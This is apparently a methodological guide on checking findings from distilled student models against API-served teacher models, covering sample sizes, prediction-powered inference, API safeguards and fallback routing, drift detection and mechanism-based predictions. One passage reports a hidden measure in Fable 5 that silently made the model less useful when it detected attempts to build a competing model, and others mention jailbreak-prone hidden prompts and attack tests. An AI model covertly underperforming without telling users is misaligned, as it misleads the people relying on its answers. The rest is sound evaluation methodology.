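| Pilot: 20 questions, with and without the sentence | 40 |
| Main comparison: 150 new questions, with and without the sentence | 300 |
| Placebo sentence on 80 of the 150 questions | 80 |
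| Positive control on the same 80 questions | 80 |
| Reserve | 100 |

The pilot is for finding practical problems, such as frequent refusals, cut-off answers or claims so obvious that the teacher never accepts them. It can't estimate the effect, because 20 questions leave a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The placebo and the positive control need no extra baseline, since the main comparison already includes each question without any added sentence. Eighty questions give the positive control about 80% power if its known effect is also about 15 points.

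The main comparison takes one sample per question and condition. The researchers test it at the 2.5% level after 150 questions. If the result isn't significant, they use the reserve for 50 more questions and test all 200 at the 2.5% level. The overall chance of a false positive is at most 5%, so this rule is valid, though slightly conservative. The table shows the power of each test under the assumptions used earlier. The chance that at least one test is significant is slightly higher than the power in the right-hand column.

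| True rise in the teacher | Test after 150 questions | Test after 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 96% | 99% |
| 10 points | 71% | 84% |
| 7.5 points | 47% | 60% |
| 5 points | 23% | 31% |

So the plan is very likely to confirm an effect as large as the student's and will probably confirm one two-thirds as large. It is less reliable for showing that a finding does not replicate. If the sentence has no effect on the teacher, there is just under a 50% chance that the 95% interval after 200 questions will exclude a rise of 5 points. If the interval includes such a rise, the result is inconclusive. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 430 questions, or 860 calls for the main comparison alone. Replacing calls that fail for technical reasons uses up the reserve and leaves fewer extra questions.

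On 13 November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with half off for batch requests. At 500 input tokens and 800 output tokens per call, 600 calls cost $10.80, or $5.40 as a batch. Reasoning tokens are charged as output, as Adi (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, so another 5,000 of them per call would bring the total to $70.80 without the batch discount. An agent study would cost more. Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session uses $0.50 of tokens, so 600 such sessions would cost $300.

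For short questions, the calls are rarely the main expense. Without long reasoning, the 860 calls needed for a clearer negative result would cost about $15, and the 1,480 needed to show that the two effects are within 5 points of each other would cost about $27. A person who spends two minutes checking each response needs 20 hours to check 600. A limit of 600 makes more sense for long agent tasks, or when people have to label every response.

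## Can the student's own answers reduce the number of teacher samples?

The plan for 600 teacher calls used the student's answers only as a comparison. They can also make the estimate of the teacher's rate more precise, because the teacher often gets the same questions wrong as the student. In prediction-powered inference, researchers run the student on many prompts and the teacher on a few of them, then correct the student's average by the average difference between the two models' results on the shared prompts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, but survey statisticians were using equivalent formulas by the 1970s, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*.

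### Correcting the student's average

Suppose researchers want to know how often the teacher accepts false claims. They draw 5,100 questions at random from a large pool, run the student on all of them, and run the teacher on a random 100.

| | 100 shared questions | 5,000 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher accepts | 12% | not asked |
| Student accepts | 14% | 10% |

On the shared questions, the student's rate is 2 points higher than the teacher's. Subtracting those 2 points from the student's 10% on the other questions gives an estimate of 8% for the teacher. The shared questions were harder than average for the student, so the teacher's 12% on them is probably too high as well.

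This correction assumes that the teacher's rate rises and falls by as much as the student's. *PPI++* (2023) relaxes the assumption with a weight, λ:

estimate = T̄ + λ(S̄_N − S̄_n)

Here T̄ is the teacher's rate on the n shared prompts, S̄_n is the student's rate on the same prompts, and S̄_N is the student's rate on the N others. With λ = 1 the estimate is 8%, as before. With λ = 0.5 it is 10%, and with λ = 0 the student's answers have no effect and it stays at 12%.

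The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, however wrong the student is. Both sets of prompts are drawn at random from one pool, so the student's expected rate is the same on each, and the bracket averages zero over repeated studies. That leaves T̄, which on average equals the teacher's true rate. If the student accepted 60% of claims and the teacher only 10%, both terms in the bracket would be near 60%, so their difference would be near zero. Even a student that tends to do the opposite of its teacher is useful, because λ can be negative, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) note in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* With a poor student, the method is less precise but still valid, so researchers don't have to establish a minimum level of agreement first.

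The shared prompts must not come from the student's distillation data. The student's error would look too small on prompts it was trained on, which would bias the estimate towards the student's own rate.

### How much a teacher sample is worth

Let σ_T² and σ_S² be the variances of the teacher's and student's results across prompts, and C their covariance. The variance of the estimate is

σ_T²/n + λ²σ_S²(1/n + 1/N) − 2λC/n

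The first term is the variance from using the teacher's samples alone. The second is noise added by the student's rates, and the third is noise that cancels because the same prompts tend to fool both models. The total is smallest at

λ = C / [σ_S²(1 + n/N)]

and substituting this value gives

(σ_T²/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use this formula to plan sample sizes. With a very large N, they point out, the number of costly samples needed falls by a fraction of about ρ².

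For n = 100 and N = 5,000, N/(N + n) is 0.98. If ρ is 0.7, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.49 × 0.98 = 0.52, so the 100 teacher samples give the same precision as 100 / 0.52, or about 192, would without the student's answers. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations. The last column shows the values without tuning λ, assuming the two models' results have equal variance.

| Correlation ρ | Worth of 100 teacher samples, best λ | Worth with λ = 1 |
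|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 132 | 98 |
| 0.7 | 192 | 161 |
| 0.9 | 486 | 455 |

At ρ = 0.3, relying fully on the student is worse than ignoring it. The benefit of adding student-only prompts also soon levels off. At ρ = 0.7, 500 of them make the 100 teacher samples as informative as 169, and adding more can't raise that above 196.

### Averaging the student's samples

A single yes or no from the student is a noisy measure of how likely it is to accept a claim. Averaging several samples per prompt removes much of that noise without changing the covariance with the teacher, so ρ rises. If ρ₁ is the correlation with one student sample per prompt, the correlation with k samples is

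ρ₁ / √[ICC + (1 − ICC)/k]

where ICC is the student's intraclass correlation, the measure from the last section of how consistently a model responds to the same prompt.

With the earlier value of 0.3 and a perfect student, one with exactly the teacher's acceptance rate on every question, ρ is only 0.3 if each model is sampled once per question. Averaging 20 student samples per question raises ρ to 0.52, and 100 teacher samples then give the same precision as about 136 teacher samples alone, instead of 110. This takes 102,000 student samples, which is feasible for short answers on local hardware.

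Unlimited averaging would raise ρ to √0.3, or 0.55, and the worth to 142. The rest of the variation comes from the teacher's own random sampling, which no student can predict. A correlation of 0.7 requires a teacher ICC of at least 0.49, because ρ can't exceed the square root of the ICC. A teacher would easily meet this condition if it nearly always refused some requests and nearly always answered the others, but not if repeated samples for every request were a mix of refusals and answers.

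Averaging several teacher samples per prompt would also raise ρ, but it would require extra calls. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) lists as an open question how to divide a budget between new prompts and repeated outputs.

### Estimating a change instead of a rate

Researchers can estimate the effect of an added sentence by applying the same formulas to differences. For each question, they subtract the teacher's result without the sentence from its result with the sentence, then do the same for the student. Both conditions should still use the same questions. Gao and colleagues compared machine-translation systems in this way and found that giving each system different inputs raised the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the data set.

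The correlation between two models' *changes* may be much lower than the correlation between their rates. Under the last section's assumptions, the teacher's acceptance rises from 10% to 25%, and the rise varies only modestly from question to question, so most of the variation in the measured changes is sampling noise. Even a perfect student with unlimited samples would reach a ρ of only 0.31, and the 150 questions in the main comparison would then give the same precision as about 166 questions without the student's answers. With one student sample per question and condition, ρ would be 0.10 and the gain would be negligible.

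The student's answers help more when the sentence reliably changes the teacher's answer on some questions and has no effect on others. Researchers can look for this pattern in the student before paying for teacher calls, though the teacher may not show it.

### Choosing which prompts go to the teacher

So far the shared prompts have been a simple random sample. Stratification divides the prompts into groups, such as medical and legal questions, and applies the method within each group with its own λ. The overall estimate weights each group by its share of the prompts. This helps when the student's answers predict the teacher's well on one topic and badly on another.

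Neyman allocation, a standard rule, divides teacher calls among groups in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its results. Researchers can estimate that standard deviation from the student's answers. If two groups are equally large and the student accepts 50% of claims in one and 10% in the other, the estimated standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so 160 calls would be split into 100 and 60. But if the student never shows the behaviour in some group, the estimate is zero and that group gets no calls. Researchers should set a minimum number of calls for every group, or they could miss a behaviour that only the teacher shows.

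Active selection works prompt by prompt. Each prompt gets its own probability π of going to the teacher, which is higher where the student is more likely to be wrong. A prompt that goes only to the student contributes the student's prediction s to the average. A prompt that also goes to the teacher, with result t, contributes

s + (t − s)/π

Suppose s is 0.2, π is 0.1, and the teacher would accept the claim, so t = 1. The prompt contributes 0.2 nine times out of ten and 8.2 one time out of ten. Its average contribution is 1, which is the teacher's actual result, so the estimate stays unbiased even though the selection is uneven.

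*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein et al., 2025) shows that the best π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1. For yes/no results, the paper approximates that error by s(1 − s). A prompt on which the student accepts half the time would then go to the teacher about 3.6 times as often as one on which it accepts 2% of the time. However, the approximation measures how undecided the student is, so it misses prompts on which the student is consistently wrong about the teacher. If such a prompt has a π of 0.01 and is selected, it enters the average as a value of about 100, which can ruin a small study. A lower limit on π prevents such large values.

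The same paper calculates how many prompts should go to the teacher when student runs also cost money, as they may in long agent tasks. The best fixed share is

√[(c_S/c_T) × E/(V − E)]

where c_S and c_T are the costs of a student and a teacher run, V is the variance of the teacher's results, and E is the average squared difference between the student's prediction and the teacher's result. If a student run costs a hundredth of a teacher run and E is half of V, one prompt in ten should go to the teacher. The study would then cost about 60% as much as a teacher-only study of equal precision. When E is nearly as large as V, the student isn't worth running.

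A study may have more than one cheap source of predictions. For instance, researchers might have human labels for a few teacher responses, a judge's labels for many more, and student responses for thousands of prompts. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for dividing one budget among such sources. The method uses their costs and correlations to decide how often to collect each combination and how much weight to give it.

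### Sharing data across related behaviours

Researchers who study twenty behaviours may have the budget for only thirty teacher samples of each. If the student differs from the teacher in a similar way on all twenty behaviours, data from nineteen of them could help predict the teacher's results on the twentieth.

A simple way to use those data would be to fit a straight line from the student's rate to the teacher's and replace each student result S with aS + b. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, prove that this brings no gain in large samples if researchers also tune λ. The reason is visible in the estimator, where the correction becomes

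λ[(aS̄_N + b) − (aS̄_n + b)] = λa(S̄_N − S̄_n)

The constant b cancels, and tuning λ already allows for any multiplier a.

Fitting a curve can improve on a straight line only if the relationship between the student's and teacher's rates is curved. For example, the teacher's rate might stay near zero until the student's passes 50% and then climb steeply. Emmenegger and colleagues learn such a curve from the other tasks, requiring only that it never falls, and then correct its predictions with samples from the task under study. The correction prevents bias if the tasks differ. If the student gives only one yes-or-no answer per prompt, its result has two possible values, and a straight line can pass through any two points. A curve therefore can't help until researchers average several student samples per prompt.

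### Measured savings

Most published savings come from studies that used a judge model in place of human labellers. Martinon and colleagues used R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts had labelled as safe or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every conversation, and its labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. It labelled 65.5% of the conversations unsafe, while the experts labelled 52.5% unsafe. The team then hid all but 100 expert labels and estimated the experts' unsafe rate, repeating this 1,000 times. On average, combining the 100 labels with the judge's gave estimates as precise as about 143 expert labels alone with ordinary prediction-powered inference, 148 with active selection and 157 with stratification by type of application. The confidence intervals contained the experts' rate about as often as they should, despite the judge's bias.

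Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*. They estimated models' accuracy separately by topic or difficulty, using signals such as judge scores and the models' stated confidence. Their estimates were 2.73 to 11.03 times as efficient.

A student is unlikely to match these results because, unlike a judge, it doesn't have the response being labeled. It has to predict that response, and the teacher's random sampling limits how accurately it can do so.

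The closest published case to a student and its teacher comes from Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, who estimated how often Gemini 1.5 Flash, acting as the judge, would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. They predicted Gemini's verdicts with Gemma-3 4B, a small open model fine-tuned on Gemini's verdicts about other pairs of models. With active selection, they needed only about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 percentage points. But Gemma had trained on exactly the kind of verdict it had to predict. A general-purpose student that has to predict a behaviour absent from its distillation data would probably do worse. The team also took the selection settings from comparisons of other models. When they instead estimated the settings from 200 fully labelled examples, the improvement was smaller, and active selection was only slightly better than random selection.

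For short questions, human labels cost more than teacher calls, so these results favour using the method to save human labels instead. Researchers can have a judge label 1,000 teacher responses and people label a random 100 of them. With the correlation found on R-Judge, the resulting estimate would be about as precise as one from 146 human labels alone. The student's answers are more useful when the teacher's responses are expensive, as in long agent tasks.

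### Limits of the method

The formula for the best λ requires the correlation, which researchers usually have to estimate from the same few teacher samples they use to estimate the rate. Mani and colleagues show that this introduces a bias and can make the intervals too narrow. Estimating the correlation can also make the estimate of the rate less precise than using the teacher's samples alone. For normally distributed results and unlimited student prompts, tuning λ helps only if the correlation ρ is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for n = 20 teacher samples and 0.10 for n = 100.

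Emmenegger and colleagues found the same problem when they used GPT-4o-mini's ratings as a proxy for GPT-5-mini's. With small labelled samples, intervals with a tuned λ missed the true value too often, and fixing λ at 1 improved them. Gao and colleagues found too many false positives in small samples and suggest a permutation test, which avoids the usual normal approximation but assumes the differences are distributed symmetrically. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels per group for ordinary intervals and a resampling method for smaller groups.

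Cross-fitting removes the bias. Researchers split the teacher samples in half, estimate λ on each half, apply each estimate to the other half and average the two results. With 20 samples, cross-fitting raises the minimum useful correlation from 0.24 to 0.35. Researchers who kept some of the teacher's responses out of distillation may be able to avoid this increase by using those responses to choose λ beforehand, provided that their prompts bring out the behaviour under study.

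The method also requires researchers to choose the prompts they send to the teacher at random, with known probabilities. Suppose they instead pick 100 questions on which the student accepted the claim, and the teacher accepts it on 30% of them. If the student accepts the claim on 10% of the other questions, the estimate with λ = 1 is 30 + (10 − 100), or −60%, an impossible rate. A less extreme selection would give a wrong answer that looks plausible. Dropping shared prompts after seeing the teacher's answers to them causes the same problem.

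The student's answers may not help at all when the behaviour is rare. If none of the n teacher samples shows the behaviour, the estimated covariance is zero, so λ is zero and the student's answers drop out of the formula. The upper limit of about 3/n still applies, however many prompts the student has answered.

The correction requires measuring the same quantity in both models on the shared prompts, so it can't be applied to anything researchers can't measure in the teacher, such as its activations.

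## How can the API itself distort the comparison?

An API request goes to a system built around the teacher, though the comparisons so far have treated each call as a sample from the teacher itself. The system may add hidden instructions, screen the prompt with a safety classifier, pass it to a different model, or shorten the reasoning before returning an answer. Running a student on the researcher's own machine involves none of these steps, so they alone can make the student and teacher look different.

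### One model with two sets of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as generally available and Mythos 5.1 as available only through trusted access programs. According to the *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

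Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, according to Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.1 і Mythos 5.1*. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) writes that Anthropic's footnote attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Benchmark scores vary between runs, so chance may account for part of the gap.

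Some of Fable's answers come from another model. Finance.ua reports that Fable 5.1 still passes requests to write exploits, and complex requests in the life sciences, to Anthropic's Opus models. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions that trigger a safeguard at under 5% on average. That average covers all users, and the share can be much higher in a study of a sensitive topic. If the fallback model answers a share w of the calls, then

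measured rate = (1 − w) × teacher's rate + w × fallback's rate

Suppose the teacher accepts 10% of false claims and the fallback accepts 40%. The measured rate is 11.5% if the fallback answers 5% of the calls and 22% if it answers 40%.

Fallback can also create an apparent effect that the teacher doesn't have. Suppose adding a sentence to the prompt leaves both models' behaviour unchanged but makes the classifier send 20% of the prompts to the fallback, up from none. Acceptance then appears to rise from 10% to 16%. Attack tests have the same problem. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. A researcher who ignored the fallback would have counted those successes against Fable 5.1.

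The API may show when a safeguard has intervened. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that Fable 5's classifiers can decline a request partway through, and that the response then includes a `stop_reason` field. Researchers should save that field and the name of the model that answered. If the finding is about the teacher, they can compare the two conditions on questions that the teacher answered in both, and report how many questions this excludes. The result applies only to the remaining questions.

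### Hidden instructions, reasoning and sampling settings

A company's chat website and its API can give different answers even when both use the same weights. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its website, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. A student trained on answers from the website may therefore differ from the teacher's API answers for reasons unrelated to distillation. Researchers who train their own student should collect the training data and the comparison data through the same channel.

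Many APIs hide the teacher's reasoning or return only a summary of it. If a hint appears in 40% of the student's reasoning traces but only 10% of the teacher's summaries, the teacher may still have used the hint just as often, because a summary can leave it out. A student trained on such summaries has also learned their style. Researchers can still compare final answers, but not reasoning.

Sampling settings can differ too. In a survey of APIs from March 2025, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek as offering only partial control over them. Suppose that both models choose between two one-word answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of the first answer becomes

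0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

Two identical models would then appear 14 percentage points apart if the student ran at a temperature of 0.5 and the API at 1. When the teacher's temperature is unknown, researchers can run the student at several temperatures and check whether the conclusion holds at each one.

### Changes over time

Some model names in an API are aliases, which the company can point to a newer version at any time. A snapshot name refers to one version until the company retires it, so it is the better choice for research, but the classifiers and serving software around the weights may still change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's own service that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and went undetected for weeks. One symptom was Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts.

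Safeguards also change between versions. Finance.ua reports that Fable 5.1's biology safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless questions about basic medicine and biology. Researchers who compared Fable 5's and Fable 5.1's refusals of medical questions would measure the change in safeguards along with any change in the weights.

A student may also have learned from an earlier version of the teacher than the one the API now serves. Suppose the old version accepted 20% of false claims, the student accepts 22% and the current version accepts 8%. The student is a good proxy for the old version, which researchers can no longer query. Without data from that version, they would probably attribute the 14-point gap to distillation. To tell whether distillation or the version change caused the gap, they can compare the student with responses they saved from the old version and kept out of training.

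### Numerical noise, quantisation and resellers

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. A changed answer to a single prompt is therefore not evidence that the model has changed.

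Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, is a real change. Companies that host open models have a financial reason to use it, or to substitute a smaller model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights that Meta had published, and 11 of them produced a different distribution of text. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Together's endpoints passed every test. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.)

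The audit covered open models because it needed published weights for comparison. Researchers can't run the same check on a reseller of a closed model, so they should query the teacher through its developer's own API where possible. The audit applies more directly when the student, or an open teacher such as DeepSeek-R1, runs on a hosting company's servers.

### Three tests for a changed model

*Model Equality Testing* treats the problem as a comparison of two samples of text. The samples can come from two endpoints, or from one endpoint on two dates. Its measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares how similar responses are within each sample and between the samples:

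MMD = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Similarity here is based on how many positions in two responses have the same character. Suppose old responses to a prompt match each other at 30% of positions, new ones match each other at 32%, and an old response matches a new one at 25%. The MMD is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. Researchers average this over the prompts, then shuffle the responses between the two samples many times to see how often chance alone gives a value at least as large.

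The formula has the same structure as the one for comparing rates per prompt in the section on behavioural agreement. If similarity is 1 when two responses have the same label and 0 otherwise, the MMD is exactly twice the squared gap between the two rates.

With 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar. The test was weak against 16-bit versions, which barely differ from the full-precision originals.

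Cai and colleagues obtained worse results in their 2025 audit. Against 8-bit versions of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to its false-alarm rate of 5%. It did better on larger models, but its power fell to about the false-alarm rate when only 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit version. Much of this drop follows from the formula. Replacing a share q of the responses shrinks the average difference between the samples to q times its full size, and the MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to q² times its full size. At 20% substitution, only 4% of the signal remains. Text classifiers did no better, distinguishing 8-bit versions from the originals with 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy.

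*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API's responses with those from a copy of the model run on the researchers' own hardware. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers collect one response from the API and 100 from the local copy. They score every response by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then find where the API response's score places among the local ones. If the models are the same, every place is equally likely, so the 100 API responses should be spread evenly across the possible places.

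This test's power, averaged over substitution levels from 0% to 100%, was 39% to 64% against 4-bit versions of three models and 5% to 13% against 8-bit versions. It was much better at detecting hidden system prompts that made a model easier to jailbreak, with an average power of at least 86%. It was also less sensitive than the MMD test to trivial differences in formatting. When one provider dropped the space at the start of each response, the MMD test reported a difference every time. After the team restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

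Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, directly accounts for numerical noise from rounding. Sampling software typically adds random noise to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Someone with the same weights, settings and random seed can reproduce that random noise and predict more than 98% of the tokens. Where the API's token differs, the method records how far its score fell below the predicted token's. Rounding causes small gaps, while a changed model causes larger or more frequent ones. The method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a subtler change, 8-bit storage of the model's working memory.

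| Test | Access needed | Sample from the API | Usable on a closed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Text from both endpoints or dates | About 250 responses from each | Yes, against an earlier sample |
| Rank-based uniformity | The weights | 100 responses | No |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, and a shared seed or temperature zero | 300 to 5,000 tokens | No |

For a closed teacher, then, researchers can use only the MMD test, which requires several saved responses per prompt. Most distillation sets contain only one. A variation on the rank-based test can use these sets, although Zhu and colleagues did not try it. Researchers send each of 100 old prompts to the API nine more times and rank each prompt's ten responses by a measure such as length. If nothing has changed, the old response is the longest for about ten prompts. If it is the longest for 30, the teacher's answers have probably become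 shorter. The old responses must be unfiltered, because removing poor answers would make them differ from new responses even if the teacher had stayed the same.

### Why these tests can't validate a student

An equality test between student and teacher has little value, because the two models certainly differ. The chance of detecting the difference depends on the number of samples. Suppose the teacher accepts 10% of false claims and the student 11%. A test at the 5% level has about a 6% chance of finding a difference with 100 independent responses from each model, and is almost certain to find one with 100,000 from each.

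Researchers need to know the *size* of the difference in the behaviour under study, which the equivalence tests described earlier measure. The MMD also estimates a distance, but between strings of characters. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the MMD accounted for only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

### Terms of use and suspected distillation

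OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms that restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models. It may be unclear whether a small student model built for research counts as competing, and an academic purpose does not by itself exempt it. Researchers should read the terms that apply to their own account, save a dated copy and ask for written permission if the wording is ambiguous. The terms may also cover an attribution classifier, because it too is trained on the teacher's text.

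Companies also look for distillation in the requests they receive. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests related to distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. A student trained on responses collected through the API could therefore unintentionally have two teachers. A large replication may also resemble distillation, since both involve thousands of similar prompts from one account.

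Some interventions are invisible to the user. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes a measure in Fable 5 that made the model less useful when it detected an attempt to build a competing frontier model. The measure neither switched to another model nor notified the user, so no field in the response would have revealed it. Researchers whose prompts concern language model training should be especially careful when interpreting poor answers from such a system. They can ask the company whether the measure applies to their account, or compare the model's performance on similar tasks from another field.

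Access can also limit who can repeat a study. Most outsiders can query only Fable 5.1, where a result from Mythos 5.1 may not appear. A report should therefore state the type of account as well as the model.

### What to record for every call

A complete record lets researchers find out later whether a surprising result came from the teacher or from the system around it.

| Record | What it can reveal |
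|---|---|
| Date and time | Which results came before and after a change |
| Provider, account type and access level | Different safeguards or a different host |
| Model name requested and model name returned | A moved alias or a fallback model |
| Full prompt, including system prompt and tools | Differences between conditions |
| All settings, including those left at their defaults | A change in sampling or reasoning effort |
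| Full response, with stop reason and token counts | Filtering, cut-off answers or a change in hidden reasoning |
| Errors and retries | Answers missing more often in one condition |

Anchor prompts are a fixed set of prompts that researchers resend at intervals to detect drift. A reasonable set has 25 prompts, with ten responses to each, collected at the start, at regular intervals and at the end. Some should be ordinary requests, and others should resemble the study's own prompts, since a change in a safeguard may affect only those. Mixing anchor prompts with normal traffic is worthwhile when using a reseller, because a dishonest one could recognise a repeated test and send only the test to the genuine model.

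Like early looks at a replication's results, repeated drift tests need a stricter threshold, such as 0.5% each for ten tests. The MMD test can also flag a change in wording that doesn't affect the behaviour, or miss a change in behaviour that barely alters the text, so researchers should also label the anchor responses for the behaviour under study. With 250 responses per date, they could expect to detect a rise in the behaviour's rate from 10% to 20%, but not from 10% to 12%.

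A judge model reached through an API can also drift. Researchers can check for this by having the current judge relabel the first set of anchor responses. If the labels differ from the originals, the judge has changed. Researchers can then relabel all the saved responses with one version of the judge, without making new calls to the teacher.

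## What can be done about findings that sampling cannot repeat?

Sampling can't replicate two of the five kinds of finding, those about internal mechanisms and those about the effects of training, however carefully researchers record their API calls. Researchers can still test what such a finding predicts about the teacher's text. For training effects, they could also fine-tune some closed models through an API, although the results are hard to interpret.

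### Equal outputs from unequal mechanisms

Suppose a student and its teacher respond identically to every prompt, and both abandon some correct answers when the user objects. In the student, a single component detects the objection and triggers the change, so removing it stops the behaviour. The teacher has two such components, which respond to the same objections, and either one is enough. If researchers could remove one of them, the other would still trigger the change. The finding from the student is therefore false of the teacher, and no prompt could reveal this.

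Differences like this are plausible because students are often smaller than their teachers. *Mechanist* (2026) describes tests of whether models can separate what is true from what a person in the text believes. In open models, the ability to report the person's belief depended on a few identifiable attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). Correcting the models' factual mistakes generally took several heads, and the mechanism was more spread out in larger models. A researcher who finds one decisive component in a small student should therefore be cautious about assuming that a large teacher has one too.

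### Deriving a prediction from the mechanism

In the invented study from earlier sections, adding "I have already told my colleagues this" raises the student's acceptance of false claims from 10% to 25%. Suppose researchers find a pattern in the student's activations that seems to represent how embarrassing a correction would be for the user, and the rise disappears when they remove it. The teacher might instead accept more false claims because the added sentence makes them sound widely accepted. Both explanations predict a rise, so repeating the original comparison on the teacher can't distinguish them, but researchers can do so by testing other sentences.

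| Added sentence | Prediction if embarrassment matters | Prediction if apparent agreement matters |
|---|---|---|
| "I have already told my colleagues this" | Rise | Rise |
| "I have already told my colleagues this, and they all doubted it" | Rise | Little or no rise |
| "My colleagues told me this" | Little or no rise | Rise |

The predictions have to follow from the mechanism, so researchers should test them on the student first. The second sentence should raise acceptance only while the pattern is in place, and the third should barely activate it. If either prediction fails on the student, the researchers have misread the pattern and do not yet have a prediction to test on the teacher.

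Comparing the second and third sentences takes the fewest queries to the teacher. One explanation predicts more acceptance with the second sentence and the other predicts more with the third, so researchers don't have to prove that any effect is zero. Under the assumptions used earlier for sample sizes, they could detect a difference of about 15 points by asking roughly 75 questions in both versions. The rest of the replication protocol stays the same.

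Suppose the researchers consider both explanations equally likely, and expect the second sentence to win 80% of the time if embarrassment matters and 10% of the time if agreement does. After seeing it win, they should be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, confident that embarrassment matters. This figure assumes that one of the two explanations is right. It also concerns only which information the teacher responds to, and the teacher could respond to embarrassment through components that look nothing like the student's pattern.

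### Measuring what a closed model relies on

Deleting part of a prompt is a general way to get such predictions. If a student relies on one sentence of a passage, removing that sentence should change the teacher's answer too. Chlenski and colleagues based their study of open and closed models on this idea. They define surrogate fidelity as how faithfully a measurement on a surrogate model predicts a measurement on a target model. The measure should apply to a stated data set and claim, distinguish good surrogates from bad ones, and need no more access to the target than the claim does.

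Their measurement for yes/no questions is the log-odds,

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

where P is the model's probability for each answer as its next token. If a model gives "true" 90% and "false" 9%, ℓ is log 10, or 2.30. If deleting a sentence changes these to 60% and 30%, ℓ falls to log 2, or 0.69, so the effect of the sentence is 1.61. The team calls this effect an attribution.

Log-odds are a small window into the model. A language model computes a list of numbers z, its final activations, and scores each token by multiplying z with a fixed list u for that token. The log-probability of the token is z · u − C, where C is the same for all tokens. Subtraction removes C, so

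ℓ = z · (u_true − u_false)

Two numbers from an API thus show where the final activations lie along one direction. If the teacher's activations were a linear transformation of the student's that preserved this direction, the teacher's log-odds would be a constant multiple of the student's and r² would be 1. A low r² rules out this relation. Even when r² is high, the many other directions and the computation that produced the activations remain untested.

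The team ran five open models on its own hardware (four sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B) and queried six through APIs (three larger Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). On BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions about passages, deleting sentences one at a time gave 27,516 comparisons. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the median r² was 0.669 for the log-odds and 0.404 for the deletion effects. Some surrogates were useless, with an r² as low as 0.031 for deletions. The gap also appeared on other benchmarks, and across all of them agreement was higher on log-odds than on deletion effects in 360 of 385 comparisons.

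As the first section explained, part of the gap comes from models getting the same questions right. Among questions that both models got right and whose answer was yes, the median r² was 0.214 for log-odds and 0.559 for deletions, which reverses the order. The results therefore don't show that models which agree on answers generally disagree on the reasons. Agreement on log-odds is still a good way to rank candidate surrogates, because pairs that scored high on it also tended to score high on deletions (a rank correlation of 0.94).

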